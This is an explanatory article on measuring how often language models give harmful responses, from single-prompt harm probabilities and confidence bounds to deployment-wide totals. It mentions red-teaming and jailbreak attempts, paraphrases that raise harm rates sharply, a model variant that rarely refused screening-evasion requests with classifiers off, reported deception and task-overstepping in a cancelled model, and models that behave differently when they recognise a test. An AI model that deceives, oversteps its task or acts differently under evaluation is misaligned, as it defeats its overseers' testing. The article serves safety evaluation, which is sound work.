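# From the risk of single prompts to the risk of a whole AI deployment

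## What prompt-level estimates and deployment claims measure

A large language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each at random according to the probabilities it computes for every possible next token. The same prompt can therefore produce a harmless answer a thousand times and a harmful one the next time. Before releasing a model, developers look for such failures using test prompts they have collected or written, but regulators and the public want to know how the model will behave on its users' prompts.

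Suppose a model responds harmfully once in a million times, averaged over the questions people actually ask it. A developer who tries 3,000 of those questions and checks one response to each has a 99.7% chance of seeing no failures. At a billion responses a day, the same model produces about a thousand harmful ones. The test can miss this even with the right questions and correct labels, because it covers about 300,000 times fewer responses than a day of use.

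Real figures have similar proportions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write that a typical evaluation set contains hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models receive billions a day. Most of that team works at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic's short account of the same work, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, gives the example of a jailbreak, a prompt built to get round a model's safety training. The jailbreak appears ineffective after failing in thousands of test attempts, but works after about a million attempts in real use.

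### Two sources of randomness

In a deployment, both the next prompt and the response the model samples for it are uncertain. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) separate these two sources of uncertainty and argue that testers have mostly focused on the prompts. Testers gather a wide variety of prompts, or search for especially dangerous ones, and then sample one or a few responses to each.

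Write p(x) for the harm probability of a prompt x, the chance that one sampled response to it is harmful, and D(x) for the probability that the next prompt to arrive is x. The expected share of harmful responses, the mean harm rate, is then the average of p(x) over the prompts that arrive:

mean harm rate = Σ D(x) · p(x), summed over all prompts x

Very different models can have the same mean harm rate of one in a million, as in the opening example. One model might have that probability of harm on every prompt, while another produces harm every time on one prompt in a million and never on the rest. A tester could detect the problem in the first model by running any single prompt several million times. In the second, repeating an ordinary prompt would reveal no harm, so the tester would have to try millions of different prompts.

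An experiment by Angell and colleagues shows how much the second source of chance matters. They gave five openly available, safety-trained models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, with no jailbreaks attached. For each request, they first generated one "greedy" response, in which the model always picks the most probable token, and then 10,000 randomly sampled responses. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful greedy response to 1.6% of the requests (five), but after 10,000 samples, 74.0% of the requests had produced at least one harmful response. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. The models' ranking also depends on the number of samples. Qwen2.5-7B had the same share as Llama-3.1-8B for greedy responses, but its share was ten percentage points lower after 10,000 samples.

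The 74% is the share of requests that led to harm at least once in 10,000 tries, not the share of responses that were harmful. It also doesn't estimate the risk in ordinary use, because every request in the set asks for something harmful. The experiment does show that a single safe response is very weak evidence of a low p(x).

### The vocabulary, on one example

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how much paracetamol an adult can take in a day. The *prompt* is everything the model receives before it answers, including this question, any earlier turns of the conversation, and any instructions the operator has put before them. A *sampled response* is one answer drawn from the model's probabilities. The wording varies between samples, and perhaps one answer in 10,000 states a dose that would damage the liver. The *judge* is the rule, classifier or person that labels answers as harmful or not. In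 this example, the judge might be a pharmacist who labels an answer harmful if it states a limit above four grams.

A harm probability therefore depends on the model, the prompt and the judge. The StrongREJECT judge, a language model, scores responses from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and Angell and colleagues counted a response as harmful if it scored 0.75 or higher. A threshold of 0.5 would have either raised their percentages or left them unchanged.

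The judge also has to look at the response, since the prompt is a poor guide to it. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) compared human severity labels for prompts and their responses, covering sexual content, self-harm, hate and violence. The response was less severe than the prompt in 61% of the pairs, equally severe in 36%, and more severe in 3%. In some of that 3%, the prompt was benign and the model added harmful detail that nobody had requested. The paper also found that automated graders differ in how well they detect harm in prompts and in responses, and that calibrating the graders on data did not remove the difference.

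When harm is rare, small errors by the judge cause large errors in the estimated harm rate. In the opening example of a billion daily responses, a judge that wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless responses would raise about 100,000 false alarms a day, compared with a thousand real cases. A mean harm rate calculated from the raw count of flags would be about a hundred times too high.

The *query distribution* gives the probability D(x) that an incoming prompt is x. Suppose the paracetamol question makes up 1 in 30 messages to a pharmacy's chatbot and 1 in 50,000 to a general assistant. If its harm probability is 1 in 10,000, it adds about 1 in 300,000 to the mean harm rate at the pharmacy and 1 in 500 million at the general assistant, although the model and its answers are the same.

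Statisticians usually begin with *independent draws*, where the outcome of one draw carries no information about the next. A thousand strangers who each have their own headache are close to independent, but ten thousand people who copy the same trick from a video are not, because if it works for the first of them it will probably work for many of the others. It is often enough for data to meet a weaker condition and be *exchangeable*, which means that their order carries no information. Cards dealt from a well-shuffled pack are exchangeable because the first five are as good a sample of the pack as the last five, though they are not independent, since each card dealt changes what is left. If a developer shuffles a month of logged questions and tests on half of them, that half can represent the other, but May's questions can't represent December's in the same way if people ask different questions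 during a December flu season.

A *confidence bound* is a limit computed from a sample by a procedure that is right in a stated share of repetitions. If a model is tested on 3,000 independently drawn prompts without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its mean harm rate is about 1 in 1,000. The procedure would give a bound below the true rate in at most 5% of such tests, but the 95% is not the probability that this model's rate is below 1 in 1,000. The bound can also be far above the true rate. The developer in the opening example, whose model fails once in a million times, could report from this test only that it fails less than once in a thousand, a rate that would allow a million harmful responses a day.

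### Three statements that sound alike

The claim "This prompt is safe to within 1 in 10,000" is about p(x) for a single prompt x. To support it, a tester needs the model, the prompt, a judge, and a way to estimate p(x), such as repeated sampling or a method that takes less compute. The tester doesn't need to know anything about users, because the claim's truth doesn't depend on anyone sending the prompt.

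"The average response is safe to within 1 in 10,000" describes the mean harm rate, which is defined only for a specified query distribution. It follows from the statement about single prompts only if that statement holds for every prompt that can arrive, tested or not. It doesn't limit the risk of any particular prompt, because one prompt in 10,000 could fail every time and the average would still meet the limit. At a billion responses a day, the limit allows 100,000 harmful ones.

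"No harm will occur this year" is a prediction about every response the model gives in that year, so the volume of use matters as much as the harm rate. Assuming a billion independent responses a day, a 95% chance of a year without harm requires a mean harm rate of about one in seven trillion. That is about 700 million times stricter than the claim about the average response. A year without harm would not show that the rate was this low, because a model with a higher rate could also cause no harm that year by chance.

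The expected number of harmful outputs is easily confused with the probability of at least one. Angell and colleagues equate the two in a footnote that considers a million queries, each with a one-in-a-million probability of harm. The expected number is one, but the probability of at least one harmful output is about 63%. Jones and colleagues explicitly seek the probability that at least one deployment response shows the behaviour in question, because for some harms a single failure can be catastrophic.

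Which of these claims a developer needs depends on the harm. The average matters for slightly wrong film recommendations. For working instructions for a weapon, the developer needs to know whether the model will produce them at all during the deployment, and a low average is very little evidence about that.

### Release decisions and the evaluation gap

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies and governments already base highly consequential release decisions partly on model evaluations. It also describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that a system's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky it is in the real world.

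They trace the gap to several causes. Many benchmarks do not measure what their makers intend, for instance because models can use shortcuts to answer multiple-choice questions. Models can also score well on benchmarks and still behave badly in use. In one study they cite, models that researchers had fine-tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. In another, models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real medical interactions. In addition, nobody can anticipate every use, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. A larger test would not solve any of these problems, so the gap involves more than the problem of scale in the opening example.

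*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that OpenAI cancelled the planned October 2026 release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after alignment tests showed more deception than in earlier models and a greater tendency to overstep the task. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, three weeks after the biosecurity organisation SecureBio received access to test it. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant rarely refused the requests in a benchmark on evading screening when OpenAI had switched off the separate classifiers that guard the system. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI provided an updated variant that refused every request. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout. The test was useful, but it covered only requests that SecureBio chose, so it does not show how often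 the model will refuse the requests that other people think of.

A precise test result can fall far short of supporting a claim about deployment. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), which documents an earlier model in the series, reports that the model resisted 99.99% of user attempts to override higher-priority instructions. That is one failure in 10,000, averaged over attacks from an automated red-teaming system, a program that searches for prompts that make the model misbehave. Multiplying this failure rate by a billion daily responses would not give a meaningful estimate, because most users don't attack the model and some may use attacks the program never tried. OpenAI built another set of safety tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average production traffic. In an update six days after publication, it added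 that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

Claims about whole deployments tend to be made in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 assesses the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". The change reflects greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Readers cannot derive this judgement from the test scores, though it may well be sensible. Bengio and colleagues point out that systems in mature safety-critical fields often have to meet quantified reliability thresholds, and that computer scientists cannot yet give comparable assurances for AI. OpenAI wants to move towards safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a system's risk is acceptable. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*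 calls them an aspiration and concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

### Four obstacles

Even with a perfect judge, four problems make it hard to draw conclusions about a deployment from test results. One is that the sample is too small. Evaluators test thousands of responses to make claims about billions, and the failures that matter most may be too rare to appear in the test.

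Before release, there is also no record of what people will ask this model. A list of likely topics is not enough, because harmless rewording can shift a query's harm probability by several orders of magnitude, as Angell and colleagues found.

The queries a model receives also change over time, as new users arrive and people who find that the model is good at something start to ask for more of it. A trial with early users gives a developer real prompts to test on, but, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge, it does not account for these changes.

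Some queries come from attackers who read each refusal and rewrite the next attempt in response, looking for prompts whose p(x) is high. These queries are not drawn from any fixed distribution. Jones and colleagues restricted their forecasts of misuse to adversaries who do not adapt, but real adversaries can.

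## Bounding the harm probability of one prompt

A tester can support a claim about a single prompt by drawing many responses from the model and counting the harmful ones. The tester can also draw from an altered model that fails more often and correct for the alteration, or add up the model's token probabilities along the responses it might write. The three methods differ in the resources they need and the guarantees they provide.

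### Repeated sampling

Suppose a tester sends the same prompt n times, each time in a fresh conversation, and the judge labels k of the responses harmful. The responses are independent and each has the same probability p(x) of being harmful, so k/n estimates p(x). *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) bounds p(x) with the Clopper-Pearson interval, published in 1934. At 95% confidence, the upper limit is the harm probability at which k or fewer harmful responses would have a 2.5% chance of occurring, and the lower limit is the one at which k or more would have that chance. Over repeated tests, the interval misses the true p(x) at most 5% of the time, however small n or p(x) is.

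If no response is harmful, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit has a simple formula:

(1 − p)^n = 0.025, so p = 1 − 0.025^(1/n)

For n = 10,000 this gives 0.00037, or about 1 in 2,700. A tester who needs only an upper limit can put the whole 5% on that side, which lowers the limit to about 1 in 3,300. The limit is roughly inversely proportional to n, so showing that p(x) is below one in a million takes about three million responses to one prompt, all of them harmless.

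Angell and colleagues drew slightly more responses than that from each model in their repeated-sampling experiment, but spread them over 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.2-1B gave at least one harmful response to 99.5% of the requests. The larger Llama-3.1-8B gave none to 26% of them, but this doesn't prove those requests are safe. For any one of these requests, 10,000 harmless responses show only that p(x) is probably below 1 in 2,700. The interval is also wide when harm is rare but does appear. Ten harmful responses in 10,000, for example, put p(x) between 0.00048 and 0.0018.

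The guarantee also assumes that the tester fixed n in advance. When Nazeri and colleagues plotted the interval against the number of samples, it jumped when harmful responses appeared, so a tester who could choose when to stop might stop just before a jump. Repeated sampling is the most widely usable of the three methods because it needs no access to the model's internals.

### Sampling from a model that fails more often

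Most of those millions of responses are refusals, which carry almost no information about rare harm. Angell and colleagues therefore sample from a version of the same model that they have altered to refuse less often, a technique that statisticians call importance sampling. Write P(y|x) for the probability that the tested model gives response y to prompt x, Q(y|x) for the altered model's probability of the same response, and h(y) for the judge's label, 1 if harmful and 0 if not. From k responses y₁ to yₖ, all drawn from the altered model, the estimate is

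estimate of p(x) = (1/k) · Σ h(yᵢ) · P(yᵢ|x) / Q(yᵢ|x)

Weighting each harmful sample by P/Q corrects for sampling from the altered model. Suppose the tested model gives a particular harmful response once in 100,000 tries and the altered model gives it once in ten. In 500 samples from the altered model, the response appears about 50 times, each with a weight of 1 in 10,000. The estimate is then 50 × 0.0001 / 500, or 1 in 100,000, which matches the tested model's rate. Five hundred samples from the tested model would almost certainly have contained no harmful responses.

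The estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions equals p(x). Each sample contributes on average Σ Q(y|x) · h(y) · P(y|x)/Q(y|x), summed over all responses. Q cancels, leaving Σ P(y|x) · h(y), which is the definition of p(x). The cancellation works only if the altered model can produce every harmful response that the tested model can. Angell and colleagues ensure this by blending some of the tested model's token probabilities into the altered model's.

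The paper reports that its estimates match those from repeated sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples are enough for probabilities around 1 in 10,000. The comparison left out requests for which 10,000 ordinary samples had produced no harm, since there was nothing to compare with, so the saving is established only for moderately rare harm. Some of the paper's estimates are far smaller, down to five in a trillion, and no direct count supports them.

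The method did less well in an outside test by Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, which used Llama-3.1-8B and 1,024 samples. Its average over five runs missed the reference value by 31% for disinformation, 44% for hate and harassment, and 129% for illegal goods. Errors of this size hardly matter for judging whether p(x) is nearer one in a thousand or one in a million. A more serious problem is that the altered model produced harmful responses about as rarely as the original (2.3% of the time against 2.6% for disinformation), so sampling from it gave little advantage. That advantage evidently depends on how well the tester tunes the alteration.

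Liu and colleagues propose a method that leaves the model unchanged. It generates many responses in parallel and pauses at intervals to copy drafts from sparse groups and drop some from crowded ones. It adjusts the drafts' weights so that the total probability stays the same. This estimate is also unbiased, and it was off by 14% to 26% on the same three categories.

An unbiased estimate is still not a bound. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance of the importance-sampling estimate into two parts:

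variance = (p(x)²/k) · [(1 − r)/r + d/r]

Here r is the share of the altered model's responses that are harmful, and d measures how much its mix of harmful responses differs from the tested model's. If the alteration makes every harmful response more likely by the same factor, d is zero. A tester can estimate r from the samples, but d is much harder to measure because the responses that contribute most to it are those the altered model rarely gives.

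Suppose a model can go wrong in two ways, each with a probability of one in a million, so that p(x) is two in a million. The altered model goes wrong in the first way 10% of the time but in the second only once in ten million tries. Of every 10,000 tests with 1,000 samples each, about 9,999 will contain only the first kind of harm and give an estimate of one in a million, half the true value. The remaining test will include a harm of the second kind, which has a weight of ten, and give an estimate of about 1 in 100. The estimates are correct on average, but almost every test gives one that is too low, with steady weights and a narrow error bar that excludes the true value. If the second kind made up 99% of the harm, the usual estimate would be a hundred times too low.

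Yang and colleagues try to reduce this danger by penalising the altered model during training for concentrating on a few kinds of failure. They tested the result on more than 300 events, such as the appearance of particular tokens, with known reference probabilities as low as one in a billion. On GPT-2 Small, an early, very small language model, they used 128 samples per estimate for events rarer than one in ten million. Averaged over those events, 95% of repeated estimates fell within a factor of about 16 of the reference. That is good accuracy for such rare events, but they acknowledge that a tester cannot use the observed weights to rule out a kind of failure that never appeared in the samples.

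### Adding up the branches

A model's possible responses to a prompt form a tree. The prompt is the root, each possible first token starts a branch, and each branch divides again at the next token. The model assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it, so the probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Adding up the probabilities of all harmful responses would give p(x) exactly, but with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, the tree is far too large to search completely.

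Exploring part of the tree is enough to get a lower bound on the probability of harm. Separate branches are mutually exclusive, so the probabilities of the harmful branches found so far can be added. Unexplored branches can only increase the total. Nazeri and colleagues use a rough internal signal of harmfulness to decide which branches to follow first. If the signal is poor, they find less harm, but the bound stays valid. They also assume that once a partial response is harmful, no continuation can make it harmless, so they can count the whole branch at once. The bound holds with certainty for the given judge, whereas a Clopper-Pearson limit can fail in up to 5% of tests.

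For one prompt to Llama-3.2-3B, each method could generate 1,000 tokens. That was enough for only 70 to 95 ordinary responses, none of them harmful, so the Clopper-Pearson interval ran from zero to about 0.05 at the model's standard sampling settings. The tree search showed that p(x), the probability of a harmful response, is at least about four in ten million. The model can therefore fail on this prompt, but the bound does not show that failure is rare, since p(x) could be many times larger.

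An upper bound has to allow for the possibility that everything unexplored is harmful:

harm found ≤ p(x) ≤ harm found + unexplored probability

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes both a lower and an upper bound on the probability of a bad response. In its illustration, a toy model is asked to list the files in a directory. The judge rejects any response that contains the location of the system's password file or a command that deletes files or changes permissions. After eight model runs, finished responses that pass the judge have a total probability of 0.58, a finished response that deletes files has 0.09, and responses without a verdict have 0.33. The probability of a bad response is therefore at least 0.09 and at most 0.09 + 0.33 = 0.42.

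Their program always extends the most probable unfinished branch, and they prove that no other order resolves every branch above a chosen probability in fewer model runs. But the unresolved probability still shrinks slowly. When Qwen3-4B continued pieces of computer code for up to 32 tokens, about 1,160 runs per prompt left an average of 25% of the probability unresolved. Another 5,000 runs reduced this to 15%. An upper bound on harm can't be lower than the unresolved probability, so these bounds are far above one in a million. The method did much better when the response was a single email address. For each of the five models tested, 15 to 26 runs left an average of at most 4.3% unresolved.

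A model can word a refusal in very many ways, each of them improbable, so a model that nearly always refuses may still be hard to certify as safe with this approach. Wadhwa and colleagues mostly use their bounds for the coarser task of identifying prompts whose harm probability exceeds 10%, and they use those results to build a certificate over many prompts. For a prompt that rarely causes harm, a tester can combine a lower bound from the tree with an upper bound from repeated sampling.

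### What the number depends on

All of these results apply to a single set of weights. A later version of the model may have a different p(x) because it refuses more often, as OpenAI's updated variant of GPT-6.2 Astra did. The system prompt, which holds the operator's instructions, is part of x, so a company that adds a paragraph to it creates a new prompt.

The probabilities also depend on decoding settings such as temperature, which controls how readily the model picks less likely tokens. For the Llama-3.2-3B prompt described above, Nazeri and colleagues' lower bound fell from about 4 × 10⁻⁷ at temperature 1 to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ at temperature 0.2, though the true p(x) may have changed less. In a test by Wadhwa and colleagues, 52 of 300 prompts were certified as having a greater than 10% chance of drawing toxic text from Qwen3-4B at temperature 1. The number was 31 when the model always chose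 the most probable token, a setting in which each prompt has just one response and p(x) is either zero or one.

A bound on the first 32 tokens leaves out harm that begins later in the answer. Models that reason before they answer complicate the bound further, because the answer depends on which line of reasoning the model samples. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 50 lines of reasoning for each of ten coding prompts from a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. For nine of the ten prompts, they could certify the answer as risky after some lines of reasoning and as safe after others. Angell and colleagues tested only single questions on models that answer without such reasoning.

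The measured harm rate also depends on the judge that scores the responses. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, separated five safety benchmarks into their prompts and scoring methods and tested every combination on 13 open models. All five scorers judged the same responses, one per model and prompt. Changing the scorer shifted a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did, with median standard deviations of 15.5 and 9.9 percentage points respectively. The scorer had the larger effect for eight of the 13 models, and they call the difference suggestive rather than conclusive.

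The harm probability p(x) of a prompt depends on how the judge defines harm. In the most extreme case, the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark's own scorer marked 97% of the responses to its prompts unsafe, while the JailbreakBench scorer marked about 12% of the same responses unsafe. The first scorer counts almost any answer as a failure, and the second requires specific harmful details. These are rates over sets of prompts, but the same disagreement applies to p(x) for one prompt, and neither more samples nor an exact calculation will settle it. In Nazeri and colleagues' experiment with Llama-3.2-3B, the judge was a list of three forbidden terms, so the certain lower bound is on the probability that those terms appear.

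A moderate change of threshold affects results less in some settings. When Wadhwa and colleagues varied the score at which a classifier labels text toxic from 0.4 to 0.8, the number of prompts they certified as risky changed by at most 42 out of 318 for any model. Estimates of rare harm can be more sensitive to the threshold. Liu and colleagues loosened the threshold in a test on toxic stories, and the reference probability rose from 4 to 29 in 100,000. When they reused the samples from Angell and colleagues' method, the estimate was 58% too low, although it had been within about 3% under the original threshold. This happened because the altered model had specialised in text that qualified as harmful under the original threshold. A tester who revises the judge may therefore have to draw new samples.

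Khan and Hadfield-Menell recommend that anyone who publishes a safety score also publish the judge model and its version, its settings and instructions, the scale, the threshold, and evidence that its labels are sound. A bound on p(x) needs the same information, plus the weights, the system prompt, the decoding settings and the length limit.

### Rewording the request

Even with all of that held constant, a user can word the same request differently. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3, a model from xAI, write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 StrongREJECT requests. Grok-3 refused to paraphrase the other four, which concerned biosecurity. The instruction asked only for paraphrases, not for wording that would get past a refusal. Angell and colleagues then used importance sampling to estimate p(x) for every version.

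The estimates often differed by several orders of magnitude. For a request asking for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated harm probability rose from about one in eight million on the original wording to 28% on the worst of the 25 paraphrases. Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 1 in 5,000 to 45%. The smallest of these numbers are uncertain, for the reasons given above, and the worst of 25 paraphrases is not typical. But the increase also appeared in ordinary sampling, with 100 responses per request on a subset of 100 requests. Llama-3.1-8B produced at least one harmful response to 11% of the originals and 61% of the worst paraphrases. For Phi-4, the share rose from 5% to 31%.

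A tester who sampled only the original wording could have reported a correct and very low bound, even though the model answers the same request harmfully more than a quarter of the time when it is phrased differently. None of the three methods connects p(x) for one wording to p(x) for another. Testing every wording is impractical because a ten-word question with three choices for each word has 59,049 versions. A claim about the untested versions needs estimates for a sample of them and an assumption about how often people use each one.

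## Combining the risks of many prompts

Even exact values of p(x) for every prompt would not show how much harm a deployment causes, because that also depends on how often each prompt arrives. Suppose an assistant receives three kinds of prompt. Ordinary prompts make up 99.9% of its traffic, and each has a harm probability of one in ten million. Sensitive prompts make up 0.0999% and have a harm probability of 1 in 10,000. The remaining one prompt in a million is a trigger prompt, which the model answers harmfully half the time. The mean harm rate is

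0.999 × 0.0000001 + 0.000999 × 0.0001 + 0.000001 × 0.5 ≈ 0.0000007

or about seven in ten million. A billion queries would lead to about 700 harmful responses, of which 100 would come from ordinary prompts, 100 from sensitive prompts and 500 from trigger prompts. A test on 10,000 prompts from the same traffic has only about a 1% chance of containing a trigger prompt, so it would almost always miss the source of most of the harm.

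### Totals for a whole deployment

A deployment claim can be about totals other than the mean. The table below gives the definitions of aggregate risk, worst-query risk and behaviour frequency that Jones and colleagues use. In the table, n is the number of queries, x₁ to xₙ are the prompts that arrive, Π stands for a product, and τ is a threshold that the tester chooses. The average severity of the model's responses to x is s(x), with harmless responses counting as zero.

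| Total | Formula | In the example, over a million queries |
|---|---|---|
| Mean harm rate | Σ D(x) · p(x) | 7 in ten million |
| Expected number of harms | n · Σ D(x) · p(x) | 0.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1 − Π(1 − p(xᵢ)) | 50% on average |
| Worst-query risk | largest p(xᵢ) | 0.5 if a trigger prompt arrives (a 63% chance), otherwise 0.0001 |
| Behaviour frequency | share of prompts with p(x) > τ | one in a million for τ = 0.1, one in a thousand for τ = 0.00001 |
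| Risk per user | 1 − Π(1 − p(xᵢ)) over one user's prompts | 1 in 1,400 for a user who sends 1,000 prompts |
| Severity-weighted harm | n · Σ D(x) · s(x) | depends on the severity scores |

The aggregate risk is one minus the product of the chances that each response is harmless. It depends on which prompts arrive. If a million queries include no trigger prompt, the risk is about 18%, and if they include exactly one, it is about 59%. The average over all possible streams of a million prompts is 50%. For a thousand queries the average is 0.07%, and for a billion, harm is practically certain.

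The expected number of harms is n times the mean harm rate, even if the prompts and responses depend on one another. Severity-weighted harm is also a sum of averages, so it doesn't require independence either. Aggregate risk, the chance of at least one harm, does require it, because multiplying the probabilities that each response is harmless is correct only if the model samples the responses independently. Responses are not independent if a service stores its answer to a common question and sends everyone the same text. Suppose 1,000 people each ask the same 1,000 questions, and each answer has a one in a million probability of harm. The expected number of harms is one whether the answers are fresh or stored. The chance of at least one harm is 63% with fresh answers and 0.1% with stored answers, but a harmful stored answer reaches 1,000 people. The 50% average in the table also assumes that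 prompts arrive independently, which is false if a trigger prompt spreads on social media.

The probability of at least one harm can never exceed the expected number of harms, even if harms from different prompts are not independent. A developer who can show that the expected number is below 0.01 can therefore claim more than a 99% chance of no harm.

Each user's risk depends on who sends which prompts. Suppose a million people send 1,000 prompts each, and a thousand of all those prompts are trigger prompts. If the trigger prompts come from users at random, about 700 people receive a harmful response. If ten people send all the trigger prompts, each of the ten is almost certain to receive a harmful response, and everyone else has a risk of about 1 in 5,000. Only about 210 people then receive harmful responses, although the expected number of those responses is still 700.

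Severity scores can also change which prompts matter most. If a harmful answer to an ordinary prompt is a dangerous medical error that scores 100 points, and every other harmful response scores one, a billion queries cause about 10,600 points of harm. Ordinary prompts account for 94% of that total, although they cause only a seventh of the harmful responses.

### How confidence combines

Testers don't know p(x) exactly, so they have to combine confidence bounds rather than probabilities. Suppose a tester draws 1,000 prompts at random from the traffic, samples 100 responses to each and finds no harm. The 95% upper bound on p(x) for any one of these prompts, taken alone, is about 3%. The upper bound on the mean harm rate is lower, about 0.3%, because a few prompts could have a high p(x) without raising the average much.

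The only safe bound on the mean is the one that 1,000 independent responses would give, even though the tester has 100,000 responses. Counting them all as independent would lower the bound to 0.003%. Suppose a model always fails on one prompt in a thousand and never fails on the others, so its mean harm rate is 0.1%. A random sample of 1,000 prompts misses all the failing ones 37% of the time, and then all 100,000 responses are harmless. In those cases the tester would report a bound more than 30 times below the true rate, but a 95% bound may be wrong in at most 5% of tests. For this model, the last 99 responses to each prompt add no information, and the tester can't rule out such a model in advance.

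Statisticians describe how similar the responses to one prompt are by the intra-class correlation, ρ. This is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between prompts. It is zero if every prompt has the same p(x), and one if each prompt either always fails or never does. With m responses per prompt, the variance of the estimated mean is larger than it would be for the same number of independent responses by a factor called the design effect:

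design effect = 1 + (m − 1) · ρ

The confidence interval widens by the square root of the design effect, as *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Dividing the number of responses by the design effect gives the effective sample size. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individuals in their answers, used 2,400 responses, with an average of 20 per prompt. It measured a ρ of 0.258, which gives a design effect of 5.9 and an effective sample size of only 407. In the example with trigger prompts, ρ is about 0.36. With 100 responses per prompt, the design effect is about 36, so 100,000 responses give an effective sample size of about 2,750.

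Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, warns against calculating a bound as if 2,750 independent responses had been harmless, which would give 0.11%. The design effect is an approximation for variances, while the Clopper-Pearson interval needs a whole number of independent trials. Kaur recommends modeling the correlation statistically instead, and asks testers to publish ρ or an upper limit on it. After a test without failures, however, the tester can't estimate ρ from the data, because every response has the same label. Without outside evidence, the tester has to assume that ρ is one. The design effect is then 100 and the effective sample size is 1,000, so the bound is again 0.3%.

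Responses to different prompts can also be correlated. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) measured this on ordinary capability tests with Anthropic's models. DROP, a reading test, asks several questions about each passage, and the correct standard error was about three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. For MGSM, which contains the same maths problems in many languages, it was almost twice as large. Safety benchmarks have the same weakness when their makers generate many prompts from a few templates. In Kaur's illustration, 25 prompts per template with a ρ of 0.1 reduce the effective sample size to 29% of the nominal size. The usual corrections for correlation also understate the error when there are few clusters, and *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, gives a minimum of about 50 clusters. Thousands of responses to 20 prompts are therefore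 weak evidence about the average prompt.

An early case from Anthropic shows why a report should state what it counted. Kaur re-examined a result in the company's 2023 model card for Claude 2. On four of 328 held-out prompts, or 1.2% (95% interval 0.33% to 3.09%), the model produced a response that scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and the card does not give the number of harmful ones. If each of the four prompts had at least one, the total was between 4 and 20, so the harmful share of responses could have been from 0.24% to 1.2%. According to the card, one of the prompts disrupted the model in about half of its responses, which is a sign of high correlation between responses to the same prompt. The share of prompts also depends on the number of samples, because with more samples the model would have given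 a harmful response to more prompts.

### One response each, or many

For a fixed number of responses, the most precise estimate of the mean comes from using a new prompt for each one. Miller splits the variance of the estimate into two parts:

variance = (variance between prompts + average variance within prompts / m) / number of prompts

Sampling more responses per prompt reduces only the within-prompt part of the variance of the estimated mean. In Miller's worked example, the model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. A second response to each question cuts the variance by a third, and further responses can never bring the total reduction above two-thirds. Doubling the number of questions takes the same number of responses as answering each question twice, but it halves the variance. The results are almost the same in the example with trigger prompts,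 where repeated responses can cut the variance by at most 64%. For estimating the mean, repeated responses therefore make sense mainly when new prompts are hard to obtain.

Claims about the tail, meaning the prompts with the highest p(x), require many responses per prompt. Suppose a model gives one response to each of 100,000 prompts, and ten are harmful. Ten of the prompts might always produce a harmful response, or every prompt might produce one with probability 1 in 10,000. The behaviour frequency above a threshold of 0.1 is 1 in 10,000 in the first case and zero in the second. Distinguishing the two cases requires more responses to the same prompts.

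A tester can start with one response per prompt and then repeat the prompts that produced harmful responses. In the three-kind example, about five in seven harmful responses come from trigger prompts, so a few repeats would usually reveal a p(x) near 0.5. A tester who wants to forecast how bad the worst unseen prompts are also needs to repeat the prompts that did not fail, because Jones and colleagues base their forecasts on the highest values of p(x) in the sample.

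The more bounds a tester reports, the more likely it is that some are wrong by chance. If 1,000 prompts all had a harm probability of 3%, about 48 of them would still produce no harmful responses in 100 tries. A tester who picked out these prompts would report a bound slightly below 3% for each, and all of those bounds would be wrong. For a 95% chance that all 1,000 bounds hold, the tester can divide the permitted 5% error equally among them. This is called the Bonferroni correction. Each bound then has a permitted error of 0.005%, and 100 harmless responses give an upper limit of 9.4% instead of 3%. Lowering the limit to 3% again takes about 330 responses per prompt, all of them harmless. The correction works even if the prompts are correlated, but the bounds apply only to the 1,000 prompts tested.

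### An exact verdict for each prompt

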